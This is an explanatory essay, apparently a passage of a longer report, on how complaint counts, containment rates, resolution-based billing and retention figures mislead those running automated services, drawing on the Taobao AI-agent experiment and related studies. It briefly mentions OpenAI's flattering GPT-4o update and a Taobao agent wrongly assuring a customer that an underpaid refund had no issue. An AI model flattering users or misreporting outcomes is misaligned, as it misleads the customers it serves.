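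Good complaint handling can even produce more complaints. Liye Ma and colleagues studied people who complained to a company on Twitter. The University of Maryland's *Beware Twitter's Squeaky Wheel Trap* explains that solving these customers' problems improved their relationship with the company but also made them more likely to complain in future than others who felt the same way about the company. The net effect was positive, even judged by complaints alone. But the extra complaints hide part of the benefit, so a system that learns from complaint counts would underestimate the benefit of helping people.

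Fornell's argument is about profit, and it does not support maximising complaints. Encouraging a complaint pays if the increase in the chance that the customer stays, multiplied by the profit from keeping that customer, exceeds the cost of handling the complaint. If keeping a customer is worth $200 and a complaint costs $15 to handle, a 20-percentage-point increase is worth $40 and justifies the cost, but a 5-point increase is worth only $10. Morgeson and colleagues, who include Fornell, analysed 35,597 complaining customers across 41 industries and found that the link between good complaint handling and loyalty varies a good deal. It is stronger in competitive industries and for luxury products, and weaker for manufactured goods. They conclude that some complaining customers are "very costly and not worth keeping".

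Fornell's ratio is also hard to use as a target, because a firm can count its complaints but usually has to estimate how many customers are dissatisfied. If it ignores dissatisfaction and aims only for more complaints, it can succeed by serving people badly. The advice is more useful for deciding how to treat complainants and how to interpret the count. Fornell calls complaints an earlier warning than market research, and users' complaints did serve as a warning when OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update.

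### Sending help where the complaints are

New York residents report non-emergency problems, such as potholes and cold radiators, through the city's 311 system, and these reports influence where inspectors and repair crews go. The parks department, for example, gives priority to the more hazardous types of report, to problems that several people have reported and to earlier reports. If two neighbourhoods have the same problem but one is slower to report it, that neighbourhood will tend to wait longer for help, even when the department treats every report alike.

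*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) estimates these delays for street trees, using duplicate reports to infer how soon residents report a problem after it arises. A similar tree hazard goes unreported for about 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. The city typically resolved the highest-risk incidents within 2 days of the problem arising in Manhattan and within 14 days in Queens. Slower inspections and repairs account for part of that difference, so more reporting in Queens would not remove it all. Liu and colleagues also found that residents report serious problems sooner, with hazards reported at about 3.3 times the rate of illegal tree damage. This gives some support to letting reports guide the crews.

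Indoor problems are harder to study because usually only the tenants know about them. In *Equity in 311 Reporting*, Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017) studied heating and hot water complaints in about 140,000 apartment buildings. They trained a model to predict whether a building would break the heating rules, based on its age, value, boiler and other features, then checked whether anyone there had complained that winter. In 5.4% of buildings, somebody complained although the model predicted no violation. In 13.8%, the model predicted a violation but nobody complained, and these buildings tended to be in areas with lower rents, higher unemployment and more people with limited English.

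The 13.8% figure is probably too high. The published counts imply that the model predicted violations in about 24% of buildings, while the city had issued violations to only about 5% over the three previous winters. Many of the buildings without complaints may have had working heat. The role of language is also uncertain. In Raval's fraud cases, the gap for Hispanic areas was no larger where many residents spoke a language other than English, and may have reversed, though the estimates were imprecise.

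The clearest evidence of how complaint counts affect an automated system comes from Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*. They collected 9.6 million New York reports about 139 types of problem, and about a million inspection ratings for five of those types. They removed inspections that seemed to have been prompted by a complaint, to keep the ratings independent of the reports. They then trained one model on reports alone and another on both reports and inspections, and tested both models on later data.

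| Correlation with | Model trained on reports alone | Model trained on reports and inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Later reports | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Conditions that inspectors found | 0.10 | 0.53 |

The model trained on reports predicted reports much better than the other model did, but it was almost useless for predicting conditions. A team that chose between the two by how well they forecast complaints would pick the wrong one for sending out repair crews, and couldn't discover the mistake from the complaint data.

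Reports still carry some information about actual conditions. Neighbourhoods with worse conditions reported more, although for the same conditions, those with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents also reported more. Reports of rodents helped predict what inspectors would find, especially when inspections were scarce. But a model given only reports cannot distinguish bad conditions from a readiness to complain. Designers of new systems have begun to take this into account. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), which describes a reinforcement-learning system for classifying the city's complaint calls, says that the findings on under-reporting have direct consequences for that system.

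### When a few people make most of the complaints

A complaint count can depend heavily on a few people, as aircraft noise complaints show. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) received 26,390 noise complaints and inquiries from 6,947 people in 2025, according to its report *Responding to the Nation's Aviation Noise Concerns, 2025*. About 2% of those people, 168 repeat complainants, submitted 62% of the complaints and inquiries. Dallas Fort Worth had the most complaints of any airport, with 3,394 from 8 people, while New York's JFK had 2,307 from 123 people. A program that sent noise inspectors to the airport with the most complaints would choose Dallas Fort Worth, but JFK would rank above it if the program counted complainants instead.

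Trends can mislead in the same way. Complaints to Australia's Aircraft Noise Ombudsman fell from 16,649 in the third quarter of 2025 to 4,128 in the fourth and 632 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the ombudsman's *Quarterly Reports*. One person made 14,598 of the third-quarter complaints. A single complainant made 3,219 in the fourth quarter and 50 in the next. Over the same period, the number of complaints the ombudsman could act on fell from 59 to 51 to 39. If an airport had started testing a quieter flight path that October, the drop in total complaints would have made the test look very successful.

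Counting each complainant once would remove most of this distortion. But it would not measure how much each person suffers, and someone who complains every day may well suffer more because they live under the flight path.

### Who should get priority?

*Should AI Prioritize the Unhappy Few or the Satisfied Many?*, a 2026 question on the quality-management forum Benchmark Six Sigma, describes a hypothetical telecom company. Its AI system finds that 10% of customers generate nearly 65% of complaints, escalations and support costs. The system proposes giving these customers faster responses and specialist help without increasing the budget. The other 90%, who are mostly satisfied, would wait slightly longer, and the average wait would rise by about 8%. Forum members have to say whether the company should prioritise the dissatisfied minority or the majority.

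The forum gives no customer numbers, so any calculation needs some added assumptions. Suppose there are 100,000 customers and 1,000 complaints a month, with 650 coming from the 10,000 customers in the minority. Suppose too that the change halves the minority's complaints and raises the majority's by 8%. (The forum's 8% refers to waiting time. That complaints would rise by the same proportion is a guess.) The total is then

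325 + 378 = 703

Complaints fall by 30%. They would still have fallen if the majority's complaints had risen by 90%, because a customer in the minority makes about 17 times as many complaints as one in the majority. A system optimised to reduce complaints is therefore under very little pressure to serve the 90,000 customers in the majority well.

Total waiting time rises if everyone calls once a month and waits 10 minutes before the change, which then adds 8% to the majority's wait and halves the minority's. The 90,000 customers in the majority each wait 0.8 minutes longer, or 72,000 minutes in total. The 10,000 in the minority each save 5 minutes, or 50,000 in total. Customers therefore spend 22,000 more minutes on hold each month, even though the complaint figures improve by 30%.

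That result depends on the assumptions. If people in the minority call twice a month and save 5 minutes each time, they gain 100,000 minutes and the change saves time overall. They probably call more often than others, given their share of support costs. But if each customer calls once and the average wait across all 100,000 rises by 8%, as stated on the forum, the majority wait about 11.4 minutes each and lose 130,000 minutes in total.

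Adding up minutes also treats every minute as equally important, which is unfair to the minority if they have serious problems. Someone whose phone line fails every week has a much stronger claim on the company's staff than someone mildly inconvenienced by another 48 seconds on hold. Customers with serious problems are also the most likely to leave. On the forum, an AI analyst sides with the minority because of the risk to the company's reputation and revenue.

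Supporters of the majority can reply that the company knows only that the minority complain, not that they are in real trouble. Some of the 90,000 may be putting up with the same faults, and the proposal would make them wait longer so that more vocal customers can have a specialist. If people learn to complain to get to the front of the queue, those who don't will fall further behind.

Both descriptions of the minority fit the same complaint records. In the first column below, the minority have far more problems, and everyone is equally likely to complain. In the second, problems are equally common in both groups, but the minority are much more likely to complain. The last two rows assume that each group's likelihood of complaining about a problem stays the same after the change, so problems rise or fall in proportion to complaints.

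| | Minority worse off | Minority more vocal |
|---|---|---|
| Minority customers with a problem | 1,300 | 1,000 |
| Share of them who complain | 50% | 65% |
| Majority customers with a problem | 700 | 9,000 |
| Share of them who complain | 50% | 3.9% |
| Complaints before the change | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Problems before the change | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Complaints after the change | 703 | 703 |
| Problems after the change | 1,406 | 10,220 |

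If the minority are worse off, the change prevents almost 600 problems a month, and the company should probably make it. If they are only more vocal, the change adds 220 problems, most of the people who have them don't complain, and the complaint figures are just as good as in the first case. Real customers probably fall between the two columns, since people with more faults complain more and some people complain more than others about the same fault.

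The company could check whether the 10% really have more faults by using records that do not depend on anyone complaining, such as dropped calls, failed payments and line tests. A short survey of randomly chosen customers in both groups could cover problems that the equipment does not record, provided the company follows up with people who do not reply. The company could also borrow Raval's method and look at outages that cut off a known list of customers for the same length of time. The share of each group that complains is then a direct estimate of its propensity to complain. If 40% of the affected minority complain and 4% of the affected majority do, a tenfold difference in complaint rates could arise with no difference in service.

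Even if the minority have more faults, complaint history is a crude way to choose whom to help. Some of the 10% will have little wrong with their service, and some of the 90% will have serious faults they have never mentioned. Where its own equipment can detect faults, the company can prioritise affected customers, whether or not they have complained.

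## Escalations and containment in automated customer service

Chat agent software logs how every conversation ends, so a firm does not have to wait for customers to complain. Firms usually summarise these logs as the containment rate, the share of contacts that end without a transfer to a human. Unlike a complaint count, this rate includes customers who would never have complained. However, T-Tech found that it counts people who gave up along with those who got an answer.

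*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Taobao, an online marketplace owned by Alibaba. A customer who had paid 653 for an order was refunded only 598 and asked why. The AI agent replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no issue. A human worker took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest. If the customer had accepted the agent's answer and left, the chat would have counted as contained.

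### What happens to 100 contacts

In a hypothetical example, 100 customers contact a firm's bot, each with one problem. The bot solves 45 of the problems. Another 20 customers give up, 15 leave without a solution but come back about the same problem within a week, and the bot transfers 20 to staff, who solve 16 of their problems.

Of 100 customers, 80 left without a transfer, so the containment rate is 80%. The bot solved the problem for 45 customers, which makes its resolution rate 45%. Staff solved another 16 problems, bringing the total solved at the first attempt to 61.

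Deflection is the number of staff contacts that the bot prevents, which depends on what customers would have done without it. Perhaps only 70 of the 100 would have contacted staff, while the rest would have looked up the answer or given up. With the bot, staff deal with the 20 transferred customers and, say, 10 of the 15 who come back. That makes 30 contacts instead of 70, so the bot has deflected 40. A finance department that multiplied the 80 contained contacts by the cost of a staff conversation would report twice the actual savings.

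The next table compares three changes the firm could make. Staff solve 80% of the problems they receive in every row.

| | Bot solves | Gives up | Comes back | Transferred | Containment | Solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 45 | 20 | 15 | 20 | 80% | 61 |
| Bot solves ten more problems | 55 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 90% | 63 |
| Firm hides the transfer button | 45 | 26 | 19 | 10 | 90% | 53 |
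| Bot offers a person to customers who are stuck | 45 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 70% | 69 |

Improving the bot and hiding the button for reaching staff raise containment by the same amount. Staff would have solved eight of the ten extra problems that the better bot solves, so only two more are solved overall, and the firm gains mostly by needing fewer staff. Hiding the button leaves eight more customers without a solution. Offering a person to customers who are stuck gives the best service of the four options, but a manager with a containment target would reject it.

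Repeat contacts rise from 15 to 19 when the button is hidden, which reflects part of the damage but not the six extra customers who give up. Repeat contacts can also inflate the containment rate if the firm counts contacts instead of customers. A customer who tries the bot three times and reaches a person only on the third attempt adds three contacts to the log, two of them contained, whereas a customer whom the bot transfers straight away adds one uncontained contact.

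### Who decides what counts as resolved

Some vendors charge for each resolution instead of each conversation. Whether this means customers' problems are actually being solved depends on who decides that a problem is solved and on what evidence. Intercom charges when a customer gets an answer from Fin and leaves, as described earlier, and also when the customer confirms that the answer was satisfactory. "Ok thanks" is enough to confirm, while a follow-up question counts as asking for more help.

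Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes a stricter arrangement, in which Intercom charges only when the customer confirms that the answer solved the problem. The pricing may have worked that way when Fin launched in 2023, but this does not match Intercom's own definition. A buyer who relied on the Stripe page would expect a much smaller bill than the one Intercom would send.

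The 100 contacts show the size of the difference if we assume that all 80 customers who were not transferred received an answer. We also assume that 17 of them wrote something like "ok thanks", although two of these still had their problem, and that 5 of the 15 who came back returned to the same conversation, which cancels the charge.

| Rule for charging $0.99 | Resolutions billed | Bill |
|---|---|---|
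| Customer confirms | 17 | $16.83 |
| Customer confirms, or leaves without asking for more | 75 | $74.25 |
| Customer was not transferred and does not come back within a week | 65 | $64.35 |
| Problem is in fact solved | 45 | $44.55 |

Intercom has a reasonable argument for counting a customer's silence as a resolution. Most people who get an answer close the window without replying, so under the first rule the vendor would earn nothing for 30 of the 45 problems its bot solved. The vendor would also have a reason to make the bot press customers for a thank-you. But under the second rule, the vendor charges for 75 problems, 30 of which nobody solved.

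Letting the client decide would create the opposite incentive, because the client saves 99 cents each time it marks a conversation unresolved. The two sides could instead agree to have a third party check a random sample of billed conversations. In this case, the third party would find that about 60% were truly resolved, and the client could pay for that share.

Intercom charges only once per conversation, even if Fin answers several questions, so it has no financial reason to have Fin prolong a chat. However, Intercom can apparently charge again if a customer starts a new conversation about the same problem. Fin also screens sales prospects, and its own judgement determines the fee. Intercom's list price is $9.99 when Fin finds that a prospect meets the criteria set by the client and $0.99 when it finds that one does not. Intercom therefore earns about ten times as much from a borderline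 prospect if Fin decides they qualify.

### A field experiment at Alibaba

The best evidence on how these measures behave comes from an experiment Alibaba ran on Taobao in August 2024, reported by Wang and colleagues. Taobao had about 38,000 customer service workers, and most of their chats came from customers a simple rule-based bot had failed to help. Alibaba had built an agent around a large language model to take over some of this work. The agent could handle standard problems, for which the company already had written procedures, and fewer than one chat in ten was eligible.

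The experiment covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba assigned 302 workers to supervise the AI agent on eligible chats and handle the other chats themselves. The remaining 345 handled all their chats without it. The first group worked with the agent from 15 August until the experiment ended on 31 August. Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results changed from the first half of the month, which removes the effects of lasting differences between workers and of anything that affected everyone on a given day.

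The Taobao data included three measures of service: chat length, which averaged 462 seconds; the customer's rating from 1 to 5, which only 17% of chats received; and whether the customer contacted Taobao again about the same issue within seven days, which happened after 43% of chats. This high rate makes repeat contact a noisy sign of failure, since some customers probably return to check on a refund or delivery.

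| Effect of introducing the agent | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats eligible for the AI | 5.8% | −16.8% | +2.3 points (not significant) | −0.412 |
| Chats left to humans | 94.2% | −1.8% | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.091 |
| All chats | 100% | −3.2% | +0.3 points (not significant) | +0.055 (not significant) |

(The durations are changes in logarithms, which Wang and colleagues read as percentages. The true fall for eligible chats is about 15.5%.)

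A fall of 0.412 is large on a five-point scale, equivalent to about one rater in ten switching from five stars to one. About the same share of customers left ratings in both groups, so the fall does not come from many more angry customers deciding to rate. It could still misrepresent the 83% who left no rating, because a firm can only set bounds on the ratings they would have given.

The AI may have increased repeat contacts, although the main result was not statistically significant. The estimate for eligible chats is a rise of 2.3 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of about 0.6 to a rise of about 5.2. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. A modest increase in unsolved problems fits the data at least as well as their interpretation of the main result, which is that the AI made no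 material difference to whether problems got solved.

Customers in the other 94% of chats did slightly better. Their workers switched to other chats a little less often and spent about six seconds less away from each conversation, out of an average of 213. Wang and colleagues conclude that the AI freed some of the workers' attention for harder cases. Pay may also have contributed. By their account, workers could earn a quality bonus on chats left to humans, while eligible chats paid by volume. This gave a worker supervising the agent a financial reason to look after the other conversations first, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of measured and unmeasured tasks would predict.

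Because eligible chats were so few, the small gain for most customers outweighed the large loss for a few. The average rating across all chats rose slightly, so a manager who watched only that average would have had no reason to worry. If the AI took a larger share of the work and both effects stayed the same size, the average would start to fall once eligible chats exceeded 18% of the total (0.18 × 0.412 ≈ 0.82 × 0.091). At 40%, it would be down by 0.11. These figures are rough, because the gain for the other customers might grow as workers had more time for them. Alibaba extended the system to all workers the day after the experiment ended.

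### What happened after a handover

An eligible chat could reach a human in three ways. One program checked for requests that the agent could no longer handle, another checked for signs of frustration or doubt, and the supervising worker could step in at any time. Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the chats that the agent started with similar chats that humans had handled throughout, based on the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's and customer's history. The durations below have been converted from logarithms to true percentages.

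| How the chat reached a human | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program detected a request beyond the agent | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.007 (not significant) |
| Program detected frustration | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker stepped in | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| It did not | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.858 |

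The last row shows the contained chats, with a containment rate of 35%. They took about half as long as the matched human chats and did not lead to more repeat contacts, so the agent succeeded by both measures. But their ratings were 0.858 lower, and because there were so many of them, they account for over 60% of the total fall in ratings. Most of the dissatisfaction came from chats in which neither the programs nor the workers had identified a reason to intervene.

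Wang and colleagues think customers probably disliked the agent's style of communication, since the repeat contacts suggest that it solved as many problems as a human would. That may be right, but customers who give up do not come back either, so the same figures could include more people who left without a solution. The comparison also favours the agent, because chats that visibly went wrong were already counted in other rows, while the matched human chats include both good and bad ones. With the harder cases removed, the contained chats should have had fewer repeat contacts than the human ones, but the difference was negligible.

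The same problem affects the frustration row in the opposite direction. Chats are in that row because the customer became upset, whereas the human-handled chats matched to them were only similar at the start. Some of the 0.928 would therefore have appeared whoever had answered. The randomised part of the experiment cannot show how much, because Alibaba randomly assigned workers, not types of handover.

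Timing probably matters as well. The program tended to detect frustration late in a chat, when the customer was already unhappy, while workers usually stepped in earlier. After a late handover, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 when the trouble was technical. A language model that scored the transcripts judged 44% of workers to be proactive after late handovers, compared with 58% after technical ones, though they showed just as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers try less hard when they think a conversation can't be saved. A simpler possible explanation is that they had less of the conversation left to work with.

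If early intervention helps, a containment target is likely to make things worse. Only the chats in which workers stepped in early had a sizeable fall in repeat contacts, and each of those chats counts against containment. A supervisor with a containment target would wait to see whether the agent could recover, and some of those chats would move from the third row of the table to the second. Duration would be a poor target for similar reasons, since every kind of handover took longer than having a human answer from the start.

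Alibaba could assign some workers only to supervise the agent. They might notice customers' frustration sooner, but they would spend all day with people the agent had already annoyed and might lose touch with ordinary service work. Customers in the other chats could also lose the benefit of having the same workers do both jobs. Wang and colleagues do not recommend one arrangement for every firm. A program that detects frustration earlier would help under either arrangement.

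The agent's speed would justify expanding it, but its ratings on eligible chats would justify withdrawing it, and the data on repeat contacts are too imprecise to settle the question. Ratings fell by 0.4 and repeat contacts may have risen, so the automation does not look harmless. However, there is no clear evidence that more problems went unsolved, and most of Taobao's customers got slightly better service. The agent ran on a language model from 2024, and current models are far more capable. T-Tech's more recent trial went better, but it compared the new agent with an old scripted bot, which is much easier to outperform than a person.

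### Klarna's change of course

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. This was two-thirds of its customer service chats and, by its estimate, the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11.

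In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost when organising customer service, which lowered its quality. The company kept its AI assistant but started recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human.

This was an executive's judgement, not a measurement, so it does not prove the earlier figures wrong. The judgement and the figures could both be true if the assistant did well on routine questions, which dominate the averages, while customers with unusual problems struggled to get help. Klarna's figures also compared the assistant with the company's human service at the time, so they could not show whether it was investing too little in both.

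### New York City's proposed rule

On 20 October 2026 New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule that would limit how far firms can go in keeping customers away from staff. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that the rule would cover any customer service system in which technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating. This includes phone menus as well as AI agents, and the rule would apply to any company doing business in the city.

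Under a New York proposal, a firm would have to tell customers promptly that they are dealing with an automated system and let them reach a person in a single step, such as a button, voice command or menu option. According to Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026), customers would not have to explain why they want a person. If no one is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the firm could instead tell them how else to get human help, such as by email or by leaving a message.

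The rule would also stop firms from advertising customer service and then failing to provide it. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) quotes the ban on "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending people to menus that don't address their question, or giving them "unresponsive, irrelevant, or erroneous information". Firms could not escape liability by blaming the technology.

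If a firm offered none of the specified ways to reach a person, the city would presume that it was engaging in a deceptive and unconscionable trade practice unless the firm proved otherwise (a rebuttable presumption). The city would therefore not need to find customers whom the bot had failed, many of whom never complain.

The fines are $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for a third or later one, and firms may also have to compensate customers. Private lawsuits could cost much more. The National Law Review notes that a separate bill, the POWER Act, might let consumers sue over breaches of the rule, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A class action on behalf of 1,000 customers could then seek up to $2.5 million. It is unclear how far the rule would apply to banks, some of which answer mainly to federal regulators.

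The rule was still a proposal on 26 November, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). Sundaram, Infobae and the National Law Review date the public hearing to 19 November, but Legal 500 dates it to 18 December. Infobae and Legal 500 give 18 December as the deadline for written comments, but the National Law Review gives 19 November.

Samuel Levine, who heads the department, told reporters that companies have used technology to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds, and that AI could make this worse. Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026) notes that the city cited research by Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy and an advocacy group. The city also used older figures from the research firm Gartner. Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules* repeats these figures, which show that chatbots resolved 58% of returns and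 cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. A chatbot could therefore have a respectable average resolution rate while failing to resolve about five in six billing disputes.

Steven Fulop, who leads the business group Partnership for New York City, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had really solved a problem. He warned that firms would face more lawsuits without a clear definition of failure. His objection has some force against the ban on irrelevant or wrong answers. In the Taobao refund case, the agent's reply was polite and relevant but wrong, and an inspector would have had to check the payment records to find the error. The objection is much weaker against the duty to provide a way to reach a person, since an inspector can test a button without knowing whether the bot solved anything. Businesses that pay for AI agents by the resolution have also already accepted someone's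 definition of a solved problem.

The National Law Review reports a different doubt from Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University. Reaching human staff may not help if they have to follow a script or lack the authority to fix anything, and customers could end up paying for the extra staff through higher prices. The Alibaba experiment partly addresses this doubt. Its workers followed the same standard procedures as the agent, yet when they took over requests that were beyond the agent's abilities, ratings and repeat contacts were about as good as in chats that humans handled throughout. So a person with a script can still be useful when the agent has misunderstood the problem. The experiment does not test Levitin's other case, in which staff understand the problem but lack the authority to solve it.

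Some customers don't need to speak to a person. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a commentary on the proposal, describes an anonymous comment from someone who had spent more than four minutes shouting at a pharmacy's automated phone system but only wanted to leave a voicemail. A system that could take a message would have solved the problem without a transfer, so in this case higher containment would have meant better service.

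The proposal would also require firms to keep logs of each interaction for three years and compile annual totals. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly, these totals would include how many interactions were resolved without a single-step transfer and how many involved customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second figure would help show when the first is misleading, but it would miss anyone who came back on the fourth day and include people who returned about something else. If the city used it to choose which firms to investigate, a bot could improve the figure by telling customers to wait four days before asking again. The logs would distinguish customers who reached a person from those who only joined a queue, but would not show whether that person corrected the bill.

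## Retention: counting only those who stay

A customer whom a chat agent has failed may cancel without complaining, leaving a rating or asking to speak to a person. Retention therefore captures some customers whom other metrics miss. It counts each of these losses only once, because the next retention figure covers only the customers who remain.

### How firms calculate it

If a firm has 1,000 subscribers on 1 May and 950 of them still subscribe on 1 June, its monthly retention rate is 95% and its churn rate is 5%. People who join during May don't count until the next calculation.

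An online shop has a harder job, because its customers don't say when they leave. *In Pursuit of Enhanced Customer Retention Management* (Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues, 2017) recommends dividing the time since a customer's last purchase by that customer's usual gap between purchases. Someone who buys once a year and last bought six months ago has a ratio of 0.5, which is no cause for concern. For someone who usually buys every month, the same six months give a ratio of 6, and the customer has probably gone.

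Contracts can make retention look better than it is. If 1,200 customers have annual contracts, 100 contracts expire each month and 30 of those 100 customers leave, monthly retention is 97.5%. Yet only 70% of the customers who were free to leave chose to stay. Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues suggest reporting the second number. They also point out that customers may stop using a service long before they tell the firm. Such customers, whom they describe as "walking dead", still count as retained until they cancel.

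Retention can also rise without any customer becoming more loyal. Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues give an example from earlier work by Fader and Hardie, in which a firm starts with 500 customers who each have a 70% chance of staying another year and 500 who each have a 20% chance.

| Year | Customers with a 70% chance | Customers with a 20% chance | Overall retention that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 45% |
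| 2 | 350 | 100 | 59% |
| 3 | 245 | 20 | 66% |
| 5 | 120 | 1 | 70% |

Retention climbs from 45% to 70% because the customers who were likely to leave have already left. A manager who introduced a chat agent in the second year could easily credit the agent with the increase.

The usual remedy is to report retention separately for customers who joined at different times or through different channels. Splitting customers by joining date is not enough by itself, because all 1,000 in this example could have joined on the same day and their retention would still rise. The firm also has to compare their first year with the first year of customers who joined later. If the later group has the same mix and the service is no better, its first-year retention will again be about 45%.

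### How a group shrinks out of the average

The same effect can hide a fault that drives away one kind of customer. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model the size of each group of users as

next period's size = current size × ν(R) + new arrivals

R is the group's average loss, a measure of how badly the system serves it. The function ν turns that loss into the share of the group that stays, and a higher loss always means fewer stay.

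A hypothetical service has 900 customers in one group and 100 in another. Each month 45 people join the large group and 5 join the small one, and 95% of each group stays. Both groups therefore stay the same size, because 900 × 0.95 + 45 = 900 and 100 × 0.95 + 5 = 100. Then an update makes the service worse for the small group, whose retention drops to 80%.

| Time | Small group's size | Small-group customers who leave that month | Overall retention |
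|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 100 | 5 | 95.0% |
| First month after it | 100 | 20 | 93.5% |
| Five months later | 50 | 10 | 94.2% |
| Ten months later | 33 | 7 | 94.5% |
| Eventually | 25 | 5 | 94.6% |

Overall retention regains nearly three-quarters of what it lost, though nobody has fixed anything. The small group still loses a fifth of its members every month, but it is so small that it hardly affects the total. The number of people leaving also returns to normal: once the group has settled at 25, it loses 5 customers a month, as it did when it had 100 satisfied members, because a group of constant size loses as many people as it gains.

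Long-run retention would barely change if the service went from bad to useless for the small group. If every member of that group left within a month, overall retention would settle at 94.5% instead of 94.6%.

The firm could notice that it now has 925 customers instead of 1,000. But if the large group gained 49 people a month instead of 45, it would eventually grow to 980 and hide the loss. An A/B test of the update would be more informative, as long as it followed everyone who was a customer on the first day. With enough people, it could detect the initial drop of 1.5 percentage points. By contrast, a manager who compared retention before the update with retention a year later would see a change of less than half a point.

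### Training on the customers who are left

So far the service has stayed equally bad for the small group. It can get worse if the firm keeps retraining its system on current users, because standard training minimises the average loss, and a shrinking group counts for less in that average.

Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has a single setting. One group wants it at −1 and the other at +1, and each person's loss is the squared distance between the setting and the value they want. Average loss is lowest when the setting equals the average of the values all current users want.

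| Larger group's share of users | Setting | Larger group's loss | Smaller group's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | −0.2 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.96 |
| 90% | −0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |

An engineer who watched only the average would see steady improvement while the smaller group's loss more than tripled. Even if the groups start at equal size, a chance fluctuation is enough to start the process. If the share of people who stay is e raised to the power of minus their loss, any small difference in size grows by about 10% each round.

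This does not happen in every system. The balance between the groups is unstable only if improving the service for one group makes it sufficiently worse for the other, and people leave quickly enough in response. A system that can recognise which group a user belongs to and adjust its setting may avoid the conflict.

In a simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues repeatedly trained a simple classifier on two groups that began with equal numbers and similarly high accuracy. On most runs, accuracy for one group dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds. By round 500 in their illustration, that group supplied almost none of the training data.

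They then ran an experiment with people, using a program that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained versions of it on 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English, varying the share of each dialect from 10% to 90%. For each mixture, they trained one version in the usual way and another with an objective that gives extra weight to the worst-served examples. They recruited 1,000 people online, and each typed out ten tweets in one dialect using one version. Participants then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the program.

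Hashimoto and colleagues used these answers to simulate how the two groups would grow or shrink. For the African-American English group, the alternative objective raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85%, with only a slight loss for the other group. If the same number of people join each period, a group that keeps 85% of its members each period settles at twice the size of one that keeps 70%.

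The experiment is better evidence that poor service makes people want to leave than that the whole feedback loop occurs in practice. The later rounds were simulations, so nobody left, and people who say they would stop using a program may keep using it. Participants also typed tweets in a dialect assigned to them, and the program was very simple, predicting each word from the one before. A current language model can learn both dialects with much less conflict, but a firm that collects feedback only from its remaining users could still neglect what those who left had needed.

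### Likely to leave or possible to persuade

Many firms use automated systems to decide which customers to try to keep. The traditional approach is to train a churn model, which predicts who will leave, and then to send an offer to the customers with the highest risk. But the model does not predict whether the offer will change anyone's mind. For that, the firm needs to estimate uplift:

uplift = probability of staying if contacted − probability of staying if not contacted

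The next table describes four hypothetical groups of 1,000 customers each.

| Group | Leave if not contacted | Leave if contacted | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determined to leave | 60% | 62% | −2 points |
| Undecided | 30% | 18% | +12 points |
| Content | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Staying out of habit | 5% | 15% | −10 points |

If the firm can contact only 1,000 people, a churn model will choose the first group, and 20 more customers will leave than if the firm had done nothing. Choosing by uplift would select the undecided group, and 120 fewer would leave than if the firm had done nothing. If the firm contacted all 4,000, the gains and losses would cancel out. An A/B test that reported only the average effect would then show no effect, even though the offer works well for a quarter of the customers and badly for another quarter.

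A firm cannot observe uplift for a single customer, because it either contacts that customer or does not. It has to run an A/B test and estimate how the effect of contact varies with customers' characteristics.

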